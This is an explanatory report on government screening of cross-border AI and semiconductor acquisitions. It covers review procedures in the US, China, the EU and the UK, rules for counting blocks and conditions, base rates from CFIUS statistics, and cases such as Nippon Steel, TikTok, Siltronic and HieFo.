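# How often governments block, condition or delay cross-border AI and semiconductor acquisitions

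## Which government reviews a cross-border technology deal faces

In a cross-border acquisition, a company buys a company in another country, or a controlling stake in one. Most such purchases need no government's permission. If the two firms are large, or the target makes something sensitive, one or more governments can block the purchase, allow it with conditions, or review it for so long that the parties give up. Semiconductor (computer chip) and artificial intelligence deals receive much of this scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) counts 11 foreign purchases that US presidents have blocked since 1990, four of them of semiconductor companies.

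Governments review these deals under two separate bodies of law. Merger control covers harm to competition, such as whether the combined firm could raise prices or cut rivals off from something they need, and it applies whatever the nationality of the parties. Foreign-investment screening covers risks to national security or public order, and in most countries it applies only when a foreign buyer acquires a company or a stake in one. If an American firm bought an American chip designer, the competition authorities might well object, but the US screening committee could not review the deal.

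### One purchase and its approvals

Suppose a Japanese electronics company agrees to buy an American chip designer that sells many of its chips in China and has an engineering subsidiary in Germany. The buyer may need approvals from four countries, even though no Chinese or German company is a party to the contract.

| Authority | Kind of review | What brings the deal in | Statutory time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
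| US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Justice | Merger control | Value of the deal | 30 days; if the agency demands more documents, a further 30 days after the parties comply |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) | Screening | Foreign control of a US business | 30 days on the short form, up to 120 on the long form |
| China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Merger control | Both firms' sales in China | Up to 180 days, not counting pauses |
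| China's security review office | Screening | Only if the target has a business inside China | Up to 105 working days, extendable |
| European Commission, or else Germany's Federal Cartel Office | Merger control | Both firms' sales in the EU or in Germany | Commission: 25 working days, then 90 more, extendable; Germany: one month, or five in all |
| Germany's economics ministry | Screening | The German subsidiary changes hands with its American parent | Two months to open a case, then four, extendable |
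| Japan Fair Trade Commission | Merger control | The target's sales in Japan | 30 days; for a full review, 120 days from filing or 90 from the last document, whichever is later |

A British subsidiary would add the United Kingdom's screening regime to the list. The parties normally agree not to close until they have the required approvals, and their contract sets a long-stop date, after which either side may withdraw if an approval is still missing. A single refusal can therefore end the deal, even when it comes from a country where neither company has its headquarters.

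### The United States: CFIUS

CFIUS is a committee of nine senior officials chaired by the Treasury secretary. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but it is mandatory for certain investments in US firms that make critical technologies, broadly those subject to export licensing, and for some purchases in which a foreign government acquires a substantial interest. A designer of advanced chips could easily fall under the export-licensing rule.

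The parties can file either a short form, called a declaration, or a long form. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It can then clear the deal, ask for the long form, open a review on its own authority, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone, in which case they may file the long form.

The long form is a notice. Its clock starts only when CFIUS accepts the notice as complete, which usually follows a round of comments on a draft. From then on the steps are these:

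1. CFIUS has 45 days for a review.
2. If it needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 further days. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or a buyer under foreign-government control go to this stage unless CFIUS finds that they will do no harm to national security.
3. In extraordinary circumstances CFIUS can extend the investigation once, by 15 days.
4. If risks remain that no condition would cure, CFIUS can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision.

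That makes at most 120 days on the clock, but a review can take longer. The parties may withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. A lapse in government funding stops the clock, as happened from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

Only the President can permanently block a deal that CFIUS reviews. CFIUS can negotiate or impose binding conditions, which it calls mitigation, or tell the parties that no conditions would be enough. Parties told this can abandon the deal before it reaches the President.

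Clearance gives a deal a "safe harbor" under US law, meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen it except in special circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material breach of a mitigation agreement. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the buyer to sell years after closing. Companies that have no duty to file do so mainly to get this protection.

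CFIUS must by law keep confidential what the parties submit, and even the fact that they have filed, according to its annual report for 2025. The report gives yearly totals of declarations, notices, investigations, withdrawals, abandoned deals and mitigation agreements, and breaks filings down by industry and by the buyer's home country. It does not name the companies, and if CFIUS recommends that the President forbid a deal, Congress learns of the recommendation in a classified version of the report. A forecaster can therefore calculate how often a notice ends in an abandoned deal, but not how often a Japanese purchase of a chip designer does, because the public tables do not split outcomes by industry and country.

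### China: SAMR and the security review

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) reviews mergers, including those between foreign companies. The parties must file when at least two of the companies each had more than 800 million yuan (about $112 million) of sales in China in the previous year, and all of them together had either more than 12 billion yuan worldwide or more than 4 billion in China. Deals that meet these thresholds must be filed even if they have no effect on the Chinese market, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), whose China chapter comes from two Chinese law firms. SAMR can also review deals below the thresholds, a power known as a call-in. The parties may not close before clearance, and if they do and the deal harms competition, the fine can reach 10 percent of the previous year's sales.

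SAMR first decides whether the file is complete. This stage has no time limit and in practice takes a month or two. After SAMR accepts the file, Phase I lasts up to 30 days, Phase II up to 90 and, in some cases, Phase III up to 60, for a total of up to 180 days. A simplified procedure, with a shorter form, exists for deals in which the parties' market shares are low or the target does no business in China.

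Since 2022 SAMR has also been able to pause its review period. In *SAMR's Extraterritorial M&A Review*, Huld lists the three grounds for a pause under Article 32 of the Anti-Monopoly Law: the parties have failed to supply required documents, SAMR must verify new facts, or the parties ask for a pause while SAMR weighs proposed conditions. The review period resumes when the reason for the pause is gone. A pause has no maximum length, so the 180-day limit is a poor guide to when SAMR will decide a contested case. SAMR paused its review of all five deals that it approved with conditions in 2025.

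In China, competition review and national security review overlap. The law requires SAMR to consider a merger's effect on national economic development as well as on competition, and according to the Chambers guide, SAMR's reviews can extend to national security and industrial policy. SAMR may therefore raise strategic objections to a chip deal in a review that is formally about market power.

SAMR publishes far more about individual deals than CFIUS does. It regularly lists the deals it has cleared and names the parties, so readers can identify and count the semiconductor deals. For each prohibition or conditional approval, it posts a detailed decision with a timetable, though it may redact some of the conditions. It also gives a yearly total of withdrawals, 13 in 2025, but publishes no decisions explaining why the parties gave up.

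The Chinese security review is a separate procedure, run by an office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. It covers any foreign investment in military industries in China, and foreign control of companies there in fields such as key technologies, important information technology and internet services. In the invented case, the Japanese buyer would have to file only if the American firm owned a sufficiently sensitive business in China; merely selling chips to Chinese customers would not require a filing. Under the government's 2020 measures on security review, the office has 15 working days to decide whether a filing needs a review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which it can extend in special circumstances. Time the parties spend supplying further documents does not count. The decision is final under the Foreign Investment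 Law, so the parties cannot appeal.

The office publishes little about its reviews. On April 27, 2026, it prohibited the US technology company Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the purchase, without disclosing its security concerns. The office issues no annual report like that of CFIUS, so a forecaster may know of a handful of prohibitions but not how many deals the office reviewed and allowed.

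### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission reviews mergers above the EU's turnover thresholds, and national competition authorities generally do not. For investment screening, a buyer cannot file once with the Commission for the whole Union and may face several national authorities over one purchase, because national security remains a matter for each state, according to Laurent Bougard, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, quoted by 高 (2026) in *欧盟外资审查新规生效，中企出海要过几道关*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. All 27 member states now have a screening regime. Cyprus introduced the last of them in April 2026, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026).

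In the European Union, the member state where the target is established makes the decision. Other member states may send it comments and the Commission may send an opinion, which it must duly consider but may disagree with. Under the 2019 regulation, which still applies, the other states and the Commission have 35 days after notification to respond, or longer if they ask for more information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will replace it on January 17, 2028. Every national authority will then have 45 days for an initial review, followed where necessary by an in-depth investigation with no common time limit. Other states will have 20 days to comment and the Commission 30 to give an opinion, with extra time if they request information, and the deciding state may not rule until those periods have expired.

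The new regulation also sets a minimum scope for review. Every member state will have to require advance approval when a foreign investor buys into a company that works on semiconductor technology or certain kinds of AI. The AI category covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (the EU's legal category for the most capable models), systems built on them, and general-purpose models suited to space or defence uses. A company that only uses AI in its products would generally fall outside it.

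European statistics on these reviews are plentiful but don't name the companies. France, for example, reports how many filings it receives, how many decisions it takes and what share of its approvals carry conditions. Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union* (2026) summarises these figures. The Commission combines the national figures in a report each autumn. Under the new regulation, it must also set up a database that records the outcome of each notified deal by company name. Forecasters would want this data, but only governments will have access to it.

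The United Kingdom screens deals under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022 and is run by a unit in the Cabinet Office. Unlike most screening laws, it also covers domestic buyers. Notification is compulsory when the target works in certain sensitive fields, including AI and computing hardware, and a deal that closes without the required approval is void. The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment. That assessment can take up to 30 more working days, which the government can extend by 45, and then by a further period if the buyer agrees. The government can also call in deals that did not require notification, generally for up to five years after completion. Each year it publishes counts of notifications, call-ins and outcomes. It also publishes a notice naming the companies in every final order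 that blocks a deal or attaches conditions, but it does not name the companies in deals it clears.

### Base rates

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which an outcome occurred. If a screening office has reviewed 1,000 purchases and blocked 10, the base rate of a block is 1 percent. The reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster chooses to count because they resemble the current one.

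Official records make it hard to count both the deals reviewed and the deals blocked, conditioned or delayed. When the parties withdraw and refile a CFIUS notice, the total counts one deal twice. China does not publish how many deals go through its security review. Official counts also omit purchases that companies dropped before filing anywhere because their lawyers expected a refusal.

Forecasters start from past frequencies because the details of a case tend to mislead when taken alone. Suppose an office has reviewed 1,000 deals and blocked 10, and 8 of the blocked deals had a state-owned buyer. If 99 of the 990 approved deals also had one, the office blocked 8 of 107 deals with state-owned buyers, so the estimated chance of a block for a new deal of this kind is about 7.5 percent. It would be a mistake to use 80 percent, which is the share of blocked deals that had a state-owned buyer.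 A state-owned buyer raises the estimate more than sevenfold, but the starting point is the 1 percent rate for all deals.

Checking the record of similar cases also guards against relying too heavily on a forecaster's own story about the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described being on a team that set out to write a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one member about similar teams, the member recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years. Their book took eight years. Nobody had thought to check the record because their plan seemed to contain all the information they needed. The parties to a merger are in much the same position when they announce a closing date.

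Past frequencies can also mislead, especially when the law has changed. European figures from 2019, when some member states had no screening law, are a weak guide to a purchase in 2028, when all 27 will have to screen semiconductor deals.

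## What counts as a block, a condition or a stall

The share of deals that governments block depends on what counts as a block. CFIUS reports that two of the notices filed in 2025 ended in a presidential order against the deal. In seven other cases the parties abandoned the deal, either because CFIUS told them that no conditions would be enough or because they refused the conditions it proposed. That makes two blocks if only presidential orders count, and nine if deals abandoned on security grounds count too.

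### Outcomes and counting rules

A review can end in six ways.

| Outcome | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Formal block | An authority has forbidden the deal before closing |
| Forced sale | An authority has ordered the buyer to give up a business it already owns |
| Withdrawal under pressure | The parties have dropped the deal because an authority would not approve it, wanted conditions they refused, or had not decided when the contract's deadline passed |
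| Withdrawal for commercial reasons | The parties have dropped the deal for another reason, such as price or financing |
| Approval with conditions | An authority has allowed the deal, subject to a binding promise or restriction |
| Clean approval | An authority has allowed the deal without conditions, or its legal deadline has passed and the law treats silence as consent |

A stall can accompany any of the six. A review stalls when it lasts more calendar days than the longest single review the law provides for, which is 120 days at CFIUS, 180 at SAMR and, before extensions, six months at Germany's economics ministry. Calendar days matter because official durations leave out much of the waiting. Clifford Chance (2026) notes that CFIUS counts only the days when its statutory clock was running. The parties withdrew and refiled a quarter of the 2025 notices, so a deal could take most of a year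 without any one notice exceeding the limit.

Some delays have nothing to do with the deal. Three lapses in US government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped the CFIUS clock for a total of more than 120 days. A forecast of when a deal will close should include those days, but a count of how often governments resist deals should not.

A deal counts once for each authority that reviews it, even if the parties refile. Withdrawing a notice to refile it is a step in the review, not an outcome. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices from 2025, but they refiled 51 and abandoned only ten deals. Blocks that cover only part of a business belong in a separate column from blocks of whole deals. The Chinese security review imposed a partial block when SoftBank was buying ABB's robotics arm.

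A count of blocks can follow a strict rule or a broad one. The strict rule counts formal orders, issued before or after closing, that the government has neither lifted nor left unenforced. The broad rule counts every formal order plus withdrawals under pressure, which together make up the total of stopped deals. The Congressional Research Service lists 11 presidential orders and marks two as never enforced, so the strict count is nine.

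Outsiders struggle to distinguish withdrawals caused by government pressure from commercial ones. They usually have only a press release, and few companies want to announce that a government thought their buyer a security risk. CFIUS could class three of the ten deals abandoned in 2025 as commercial because it knew what it had told the parties. Under a workable test for outsiders, a withdrawal counts as pressure if the authority or one of the parties blames the review, or if the long-stop date passed with an approval missing. All others count as commercial, which will miss some cases of pressure. A buyer that refuses expensive conditions has also made a commercial choice, but it would not have faced that choice without the review, and CFIUS sensibly counts such deals among the other seven.

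### Nippon Steel and US Steel

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy United States Steel for $14.1 billion. CFIUS received notice of the deal on March 14, 2024, and did not refer it to the President until December 23, so the review counts as a stall. Its member agencies disagreed about what to recommend. President Biden blocked the purchase on January 3, 2025, the first time a president had used this power against a buyer from a close ally, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025).

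The order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal but let CFIUS extend the period. The companies sued three days later. CFIUS then moved the deadline from February 2 to June 18, the companies' own target date for completing the merger, as Bloomberg reported in *US Extends Deadline for Nippon Steel to End US Steel Bid* (2025). The order therefore never forced them to abandon the deal.

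President Trump ordered a new review in April. His order of June 13, published under the same title (Federal Register, 2025), kept the ban "unless" the companies signed a security agreement and continued to comply with it. They closed the purchase five days later. Under the published terms, listed in Hunton's *Nippon Steel Completes Acquisition of US Steel Under National Security Agreement*, Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, more than three-quarters of the purchase price. It also accepted a "golden share", which lets the US government appoint a board member and lets the President veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

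The case is an approval with conditions under the strict rule and a block, dated January 3, 2025, under the broad rule. A count made that spring would have shown a block under either rule. CFIUS counts the deal twice in its own statistics. It lists the January order among the presidential decisions for 2024, the year the review began, and the June agreement as an additional mitigation agreement for 2025.

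### ByteDance and Musical.ly

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, bought a similar app called Musical.ly in 2017 and later merged the two. The White House's *Order Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd*, dated August 14, 2020, gave ByteDance 90 days, extendable by 30, to sell the assets behind TikTok's American operation and the data of its American users. TikTok sued, the government did not enforce the order, and ByteDance kept the business for more than five years.

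A different law eventually forced a sale. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement. In September 2025, in the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), he approved a plan for ByteDance to keep less than 20 percent of a new American joint venture. He also amended the 2020 order so that its ban would lapse once CFIUS signed an agreement with certain investors in the venture. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, with ByteDance still licensing its algorithm to the new owners, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). MLex's *US DOJ asks court for continued abeyance in TikTok suit against CFIUS* (2026) reports that two days earlier the Justice Department told a court that CFIUS and the investors were still working towards their agreement.

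Under the broad rule, the TikTok case is a forced sale dated August 2020. Under the strict rule it is not a block, because the government did not enforce the order. It stays unresolved until CFIUS signs, and then becomes an approval with very heavy conditions. Counting the 2026 sale as a late success of the 2020 order would credit CFIUS with something Congress did. The matter may not be over, because plaintiffs were still contesting the sale in court in June 2026, according to MLex's *Investors defend US case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026).

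Unenforced orders may become rarer. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Takes Unprecedented Action to Enforce CFIUS Divestment Order* describes a lawsuit in which the Justice Department asked a federal district court to make a buyer comply. Under the strict rule, an order still counts as a block while the government is suing to enforce it.

### GlobalWafers and Siltronic

GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of the silicon discs used to make chips, offered €4.35 billion for its Munich rival Siltronic. It did not have to notify the German government, which began requiring notification of semiconductor deals only in 2021. The companies still asked the economics ministry in December 2020 for a certificate that it had no objection, according to Hogan Lovells' *German FDI regulator spoils GlobalWafers' €4.35 billion Siltronic deal*. The ministry had not decided when the offer expired on January 31, 2022.

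The ministry's spokesperson said it had run out of time to finish the necessary steps, in particular its study of the Chinese competition approval, as Burger and Rinke (2022) reported in *GlobalWafers' Siltronic deal fails as Germany misses deadline*. SAMR had announced that conditional approval only on January 21. The ministry wanted to check whether GlobalWafers' promises to China affected its own review.

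Under German law, a deal is cleared if the ministry misses its statutory deadline, and GlobalWafers asked a court to rule that its deal had been cleared this way. The court refused because the statutory period had been suspended until the Chinese authority decided. The period is also suspended when the ministry requests information or negotiates conditions. The deadline in the offer kept running, so the deal expired before the ministry had decided or was deemed to have consented.

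It is unclear whether Germany's delay amounted to a refusal. GlobalWafers said it had made "extremely far-reaching" proposals to meet the government's concerns, according to Competition Policy International's *Germany Fails to Approve $5B Chip Deal with Taiwan*. In *Investment control*, the lawyers Wiedmann and Hoppen (2022) call the result a de facto prohibition through the length of the proceedings. But the Chinese decision did come late, and the German ministry said it would review a new offer. The ministry's motive remains unproven, partly because it issued no prohibition and so did not have to justify one.

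Under the broad rule, motive doesn't matter. GlobalWafers' bid for Siltronic counts as a withdrawal under pressure, and therefore a stopped deal, because the contract's deadline passed with an approval missing. Under the strict rule, Germany's part counts as a stall, not a block. SAMR's review of the same deal counts separately as an approval with conditions. The broad coding is the better guide to whether GlobalWafers would end up owning Siltronic. Within days of the deadline, Siltronic's chief executive said an unchanged offer had become less attractive because chips were scarce and prices were rising, and GlobalWafers had to pay a €50 million termination fee.

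### When to record the outcome

A review's outcome can change after the first final decision, so one solution is to record both that decision and the state of the deal exactly 12 months later. Nippon Steel's purchase would then count as a formal block that became a conditional approval, and ByteDance's as an order to sell that was still unenforced a year later. Changes after 12 months go in a note and don't affect the count.

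The fixed interval matters because older orders have had more time than newer ones to end up unenforced. Two of the 11 presidential orders, or 18 percent, have done so. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be half or double that, and the status of the orders from 2025 and 2026 could still change.

Deals still under review belong in the table too, marked as pending. Leaving them out excludes the slowest reviews, including those of the deals most likely to fail, and makes approval look quicker and more certain than it is.

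### How severe a condition is

"Approval with conditions" is a wide category. CFIUS says it adopted mitigation measures and conditions for 25 notices filed in 2025, about 12 percent of the total. Only 15 of these were approvals with a mitigation agreement, or about 7 percent of all notices filed that year. The rest include the two presidential orders and temporary protections during a review or while the parties wound up an abandoned deal. Conditions on approved deals also vary widely. They may only require the buyer to file an annual report, or they may remove most of what it hoped to gain. A simple scale separates these conditions by how much control the buyer loses.

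| Level | What the buyer loses | A real condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paperwork | Some time and privacy | Notice and approval before foreign nationals visit the US business (CFIUS, 2025) |
| 2. Restricted access | Use of part of what it bought | Only authorized people may have access to certain technology (CFIUS, 2025) |
| 3. Shared control | The final say on some business decisions | The golden share in US Steel (Hunton) |
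| 4. Loss of control | The business itself, or a large part of it | ByteDance must hold less than 20 percent of TikTok's US venture (White House) |

An obvious weakness of these levels is that the same condition can affect buyers very differently. A ban on moving a chip designer's technology abroad would matter little to a pension fund that wants the dividends, but it could ruin the deal for a rival chip company that wants the designs. The level should therefore be based on the condition's text, which outsiders can check, with a note if the condition defeats the buyer's stated purpose. Level 4 conditions can leave a buyer with as little as a block would, so any count of stopped deals should also list level 4 approvals separately.

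The scale also covers only public information, and even the Nippon Steel terms are known mainly from the companies' press release. Hunton warns that such a political case may be a poor guide to ordinary ones. The harshest conditions may never be counted as conditions, because buyers refuse them and the deals are recorded as withdrawals.

### Wording a forecasting question

Suppose someone had asked in 2024, "Will the US government block Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel by the end of 2025?" After the January order the answer looked like yes, and after June it looked like no. Two narrower questions would have resolved cleanly:

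- Will the President issue an order prohibiting the purchase before the end of 2025? A later change to the order does not alter the answer.
- Will Nippon Steel own a majority of US Steel's shares on December 31, 2025?

Both resolve to yes. For Siltronic, people would have disputed the answer to "Will Germany block the deal?", but the answer to "Will the ministry approve the deal by January 31, 2022?" is no.

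The question should also name the source that settles it, because good sources count blocks differently. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) counts a block in the year of the order, while CFIUS counts it in the year the review began. For 2024, CRS counts one block and CFIUS counts two. For 2025, both count two, but the deals differ. CRS lists US Steel and Jupiter Systems, a maker of audiovisual equipment. CFIUS leaves out US Steel and includes HieFo's purchase of assets from the chipmaker Emcore, which the President prohibited in January 2026. Because CFIUS keeps its clearances confidential, a question about approval should be settled by an announcement from one of the companies.

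A forecasting question with several possible answers needs a "still under review" option and a rule for blocks that cover only part of the business. It should close after the contract's long-stop date. If it closes earlier, a forecaster who correctly predicted the review's eventual result can still be marked wrong because the authorities have not finished.

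## The United States: the CFIUS record

Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices with CFIUS, and presidents issued nine orders against the deals, or about one for every 250 notices. The yearly figures come from CFIUS's 2025 annual report, which lists each presidential decision under the year the review began.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
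|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 74 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 2 |
| Total | 2,263 | 1,261 | 555 | 9 |

Parties withdrew a quarter of the notices, usually to gain time. In 2025 CFIUS had usually told them that their deal posed a security risk, and they wanted longer to consider CFIUS's terms before refiling. Counting every withdrawal as a failed deal would give a failure rate of 29 percent for 2025, which is several times too high.

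Presidential orders have come unevenly, with none from 2021 to 2023. At the ten-year average rate, the 791 notices in those years would have led to about three orders, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly 4 percent. That figure somewhat overstates how unusual the gap is, because any long record contains a quiet stretch that looks unlikely afterwards. Still, the rate probably does differ between administrations. There have been four decisions in the 416 notices since 2023, a rate of about 1 percent.

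The early years are also a poor match for the present because the law has changed. A 2018 statute lengthened the first stage of a review from 30 days to 45, which gave CFIUS more time to clear a deal without an investigation. The share of notices that went to investigation fell from 69 percent in 2018 to 49 percent in 2019. Since 2020, parties to almost any deal have been able to file a declaration, the short form, instead of a notice. CFIUS cleared 594 of the 925 declarations it received from 2018 to 2025 without asking for anything more. Many easy deals are therefore no longer filed as notices, so a notice filed today is probably a harder case than one filed in 2016.

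### Stopped deals in 2025

The 2025 figures support at least four different rates.

| Stopped deals | Counted against | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 presidential orders | 207 notices | 1.0% |
| 9 (the orders, plus 7 deals abandoned over security) | 207 notices | 4.3% |
| 9 | 156 notices that the parties did not refile | 5.8% |
| 9 | 248 filings (the 156 notices, plus 92 cleared declarations) | 3.6% |

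A deal can be stopped without a presidential order, and some deals involve more than one notice, so the 1.0 percent rate does not measure the share of deals stopped. The rate is also misleading for a buyer who files before closing, because both orders undid purchases that the buyers had completed without telling CFIUS. No notice that parties filed unprompted in 2025 has led to a presidential order.

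Adding the seven abandoned deals gives 4.3 percent. That figure is accurate only if CFIUS correctly separated deals that failed over security from those that failed for commercial reasons, and a buyer facing a long review may well find a commercial reason to withdraw.

Refiled notices inflate the denominator. Parties refiled 51 notices, 37 of them in 2025, so those 37 deals appear twice in the 207. Counting each deal once leaves 170. The other 14 notices were refiled in 2026, so their outcomes belong to the next report. Of the 156 deals that had an outcome, nine, or 5.8 percent, were stopped. Leaving out the 14 assumes that they will turn out like the rest, which may be optimistic, since CFIUS had found a security risk in most refiled deals. The rate would be 5.3 percent (9 of 170) if all 14 cleared and 13.5 percent (23 of 170) if all 14 were stopped.

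The 3.6 percent rate also counts the 92 deals that CFIUS cleared through declarations, the short form of filing. It is the best of the four rates for a deal whose form of filing is still unknown. It excludes another 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice, to avoid counting those deals twice. CFIUS could not reach a conclusion on 11 more. Those parties could close without a safe harbor or file a notice, and the annual report does not give the number that did each. If all 11 closed without filing a notice, including them would lower the rate to 3.5 percent.

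The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025* reports that CFIUS cleared 67 percent of distinct transactions in the first stage, which supports this reconstruction. The tables imply that CFIUS cleared 92 declarations and 90 notices at that stage, or 182 deals. That is 67 percent of the 273 distinct transactions, which comprise 170 deals with a notice, 92 cleared declarations and 11 inconclusive ones.

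A deal is more likely to be stopped once it has gone to investigation. Of the 114 notices that went to investigation in 2025, parties refiled between 48 and 51. The exact number is unknown because CFIUS does not say what became of three notices withdrawn before investigation. Of the 63 to 66 notices that ended in investigation, six to nine involved deals that were stopped, or 10 to 14 percent.

All these rates rest on very few cases. If the true rate were constant, nine stopped deals out of 156 would be consistent with a rate of about 3 to 11 percent. The 2024 rate falls within that range. The Congressional Research Service reports seven deals abandoned over security that year and two presidential decisions, for a total of nine, or 4.3 percent of 209 notices.

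### Approvals with conditions

The 15 deals that CFIUS cleared with a mitigation agreement in 2025 make up 7.2 percent of all notices and 9.6 percent of the 156 that reached an end. A buyer who expects approval and wants to know whether it will carry conditions should look only at cleared deals. About 144 notices ended in clearance, so the rate is 10.4 percent, or 6.4 percent if the 92 cleared declarations count too. (The figure of 144 may be slightly high, because CFIUS rejected three notices during the year and does not say whether they are among the 207.)

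Conditions used to be more common. According to its annual reports, CFIUS cleared 41 transactions with mitigation in 2022, or 14.3 percent of notices, and 16 in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Fewer filings explain only part of the drop. At the 2022 rate, the 209 notices of 2024 would have produced about 30 mitigation agreements, 14 more than they did.

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of February 21, 2025, does not explain the drop in mitigation agreements, which had happened by 2024. The count then moved only from 16 to 15. The memorandum told agencies to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from "foreign adversary" countries, and to prefer specific steps that a company can finish by a set date. CFIUS does not publish the nationality of the buyers who signed agreements, so nobody outside government can check whether Chinese buyers received fewer.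 The measures CFIUS describes for 2025 still include many with no natural end, such as annual reports, independent audits and a security officer whom the government must approve.

The policy could still hurt buyers. If CFIUS will not accept a long-running agreement, it may refuse deals that it would once have allowed on conditions. There would then be fewer agreements and more abandoned deals. So far, agreements have become rarer, but that decline began before the policy, and the number of stopped deals was nine in both 2024 and 2025.

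The typical conditions could be expensive for a chip company. They include limits on sharing intellectual property with the new owner, a requirement to keep certain facilities in the United States, and a promise to continue supplying the US government for a set period. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and officials made 40 site visits during the year to check on them. The golden share in US Steel remains an exception, though Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) suggests that similar terms may become relevant in other high-profile deals involving industrial capacity, supply chains or symbolic American assets.

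### The 11 presidential prohibitions

The Congressional Research Service lists every deal that a president has prohibited under the screening law. The last column of its table distinguishes deals blocked before closing from forced sales.

| Year | Target | Buyer | Target's business | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | MAMCO | CATIC | Aerospace | Forced sale |
| 2012 | Four wind farms | Ralls (Sany Group) | Renewable energy | Forced sale |
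| 2016 | Aixtron | Grand Chip (China IC Fund) | Semiconductors | Block |
| 2017 | Lattice | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors | Block |
| 2018 | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors | Block |
| 2020 | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software | Forced sale |
| 2020 | Musical.ly | ByteDance | Digital platform | Forced sale, not enforced |
| 2024 | Land in Cheyenne, Wyoming | MineOne | Crypto mining | Forced sale |
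| 2025 | US Steel | Nippon Steel | Steel | Block, not enforced |
| 2025 | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Audiovisual equipment | Forced sale |
| 2026 | Emcore's chip business | HieFo | Semiconductors | Forced sale |

The President must announce each decision, so any later order would be public, and none had appeared by early December 2026.

All but two of the 11 buyers, Broadcom and Nippon Steel, had Chinese owners or a Chinese citizen in control. This doesn't mean that presidents block most Chinese purchases, for the reason given earlier about state-owned buyers. Seven of the 11 orders undid purchases that had already closed.

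Three of the four semiconductor orders came before closing. In 2016 the Chinese fund Grand Chip offered to buy Aixtron, a German company that makes machines for depositing the thin layers inside a chip. President Obama's order covered only Aixtron's American business, but it led Grand Chip to let its offer for the whole company lapse within days.

Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm backed by Chinese state money. The parties withdrew and refiled their CFIUS notice before President Trump prohibited the purchase in September 2017. The Treasury cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the deal and the US government's own use of Lattice's products. The same concerns would apply if a similar buyer tried to acquire an AI chip designer today.

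Broadcom's $117 billion bid for Qualcomm, a designer of phone chips, was unusual because Broadcom was then based in Singapore and Qualcomm's board did not want to sell. Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review the bid. The committee's main worry was that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and leave Chinese firms to dominate 5G, the mobile network standard. President Trump prohibited the takeover in March 2018, before the companies had reached any agreement. The case shows that the United States can stop a buyer from a friendly country over what it might do to American technological leadership, and that a target can use the review to resist a takeover.

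### HieFo and Emcore

The most recent prohibition concerned a far smaller business. On April 30, 2024, Emcore, an aerospace and defence company, sold its digital-chip business and a chip factory to a new company called HieFo. The price was $2.92 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). The business makes chips from indium phosphide, which makes them suitable for optical transceivers. Data centers use these devices to link their computers by converting electrical signals to light and back.

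HieFo was incorporated in Delaware and was buying from another American company. The business's own managers had formed HieFo to carry out the buyout. But a Chinese citizen had co-founded HieFo and led it, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026). Under CFIUS rules, a US company counts as a foreign buyer if a foreign person controls it, and Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns* concludes that the committee looked through HieFo's ownership and leadership to find that person.

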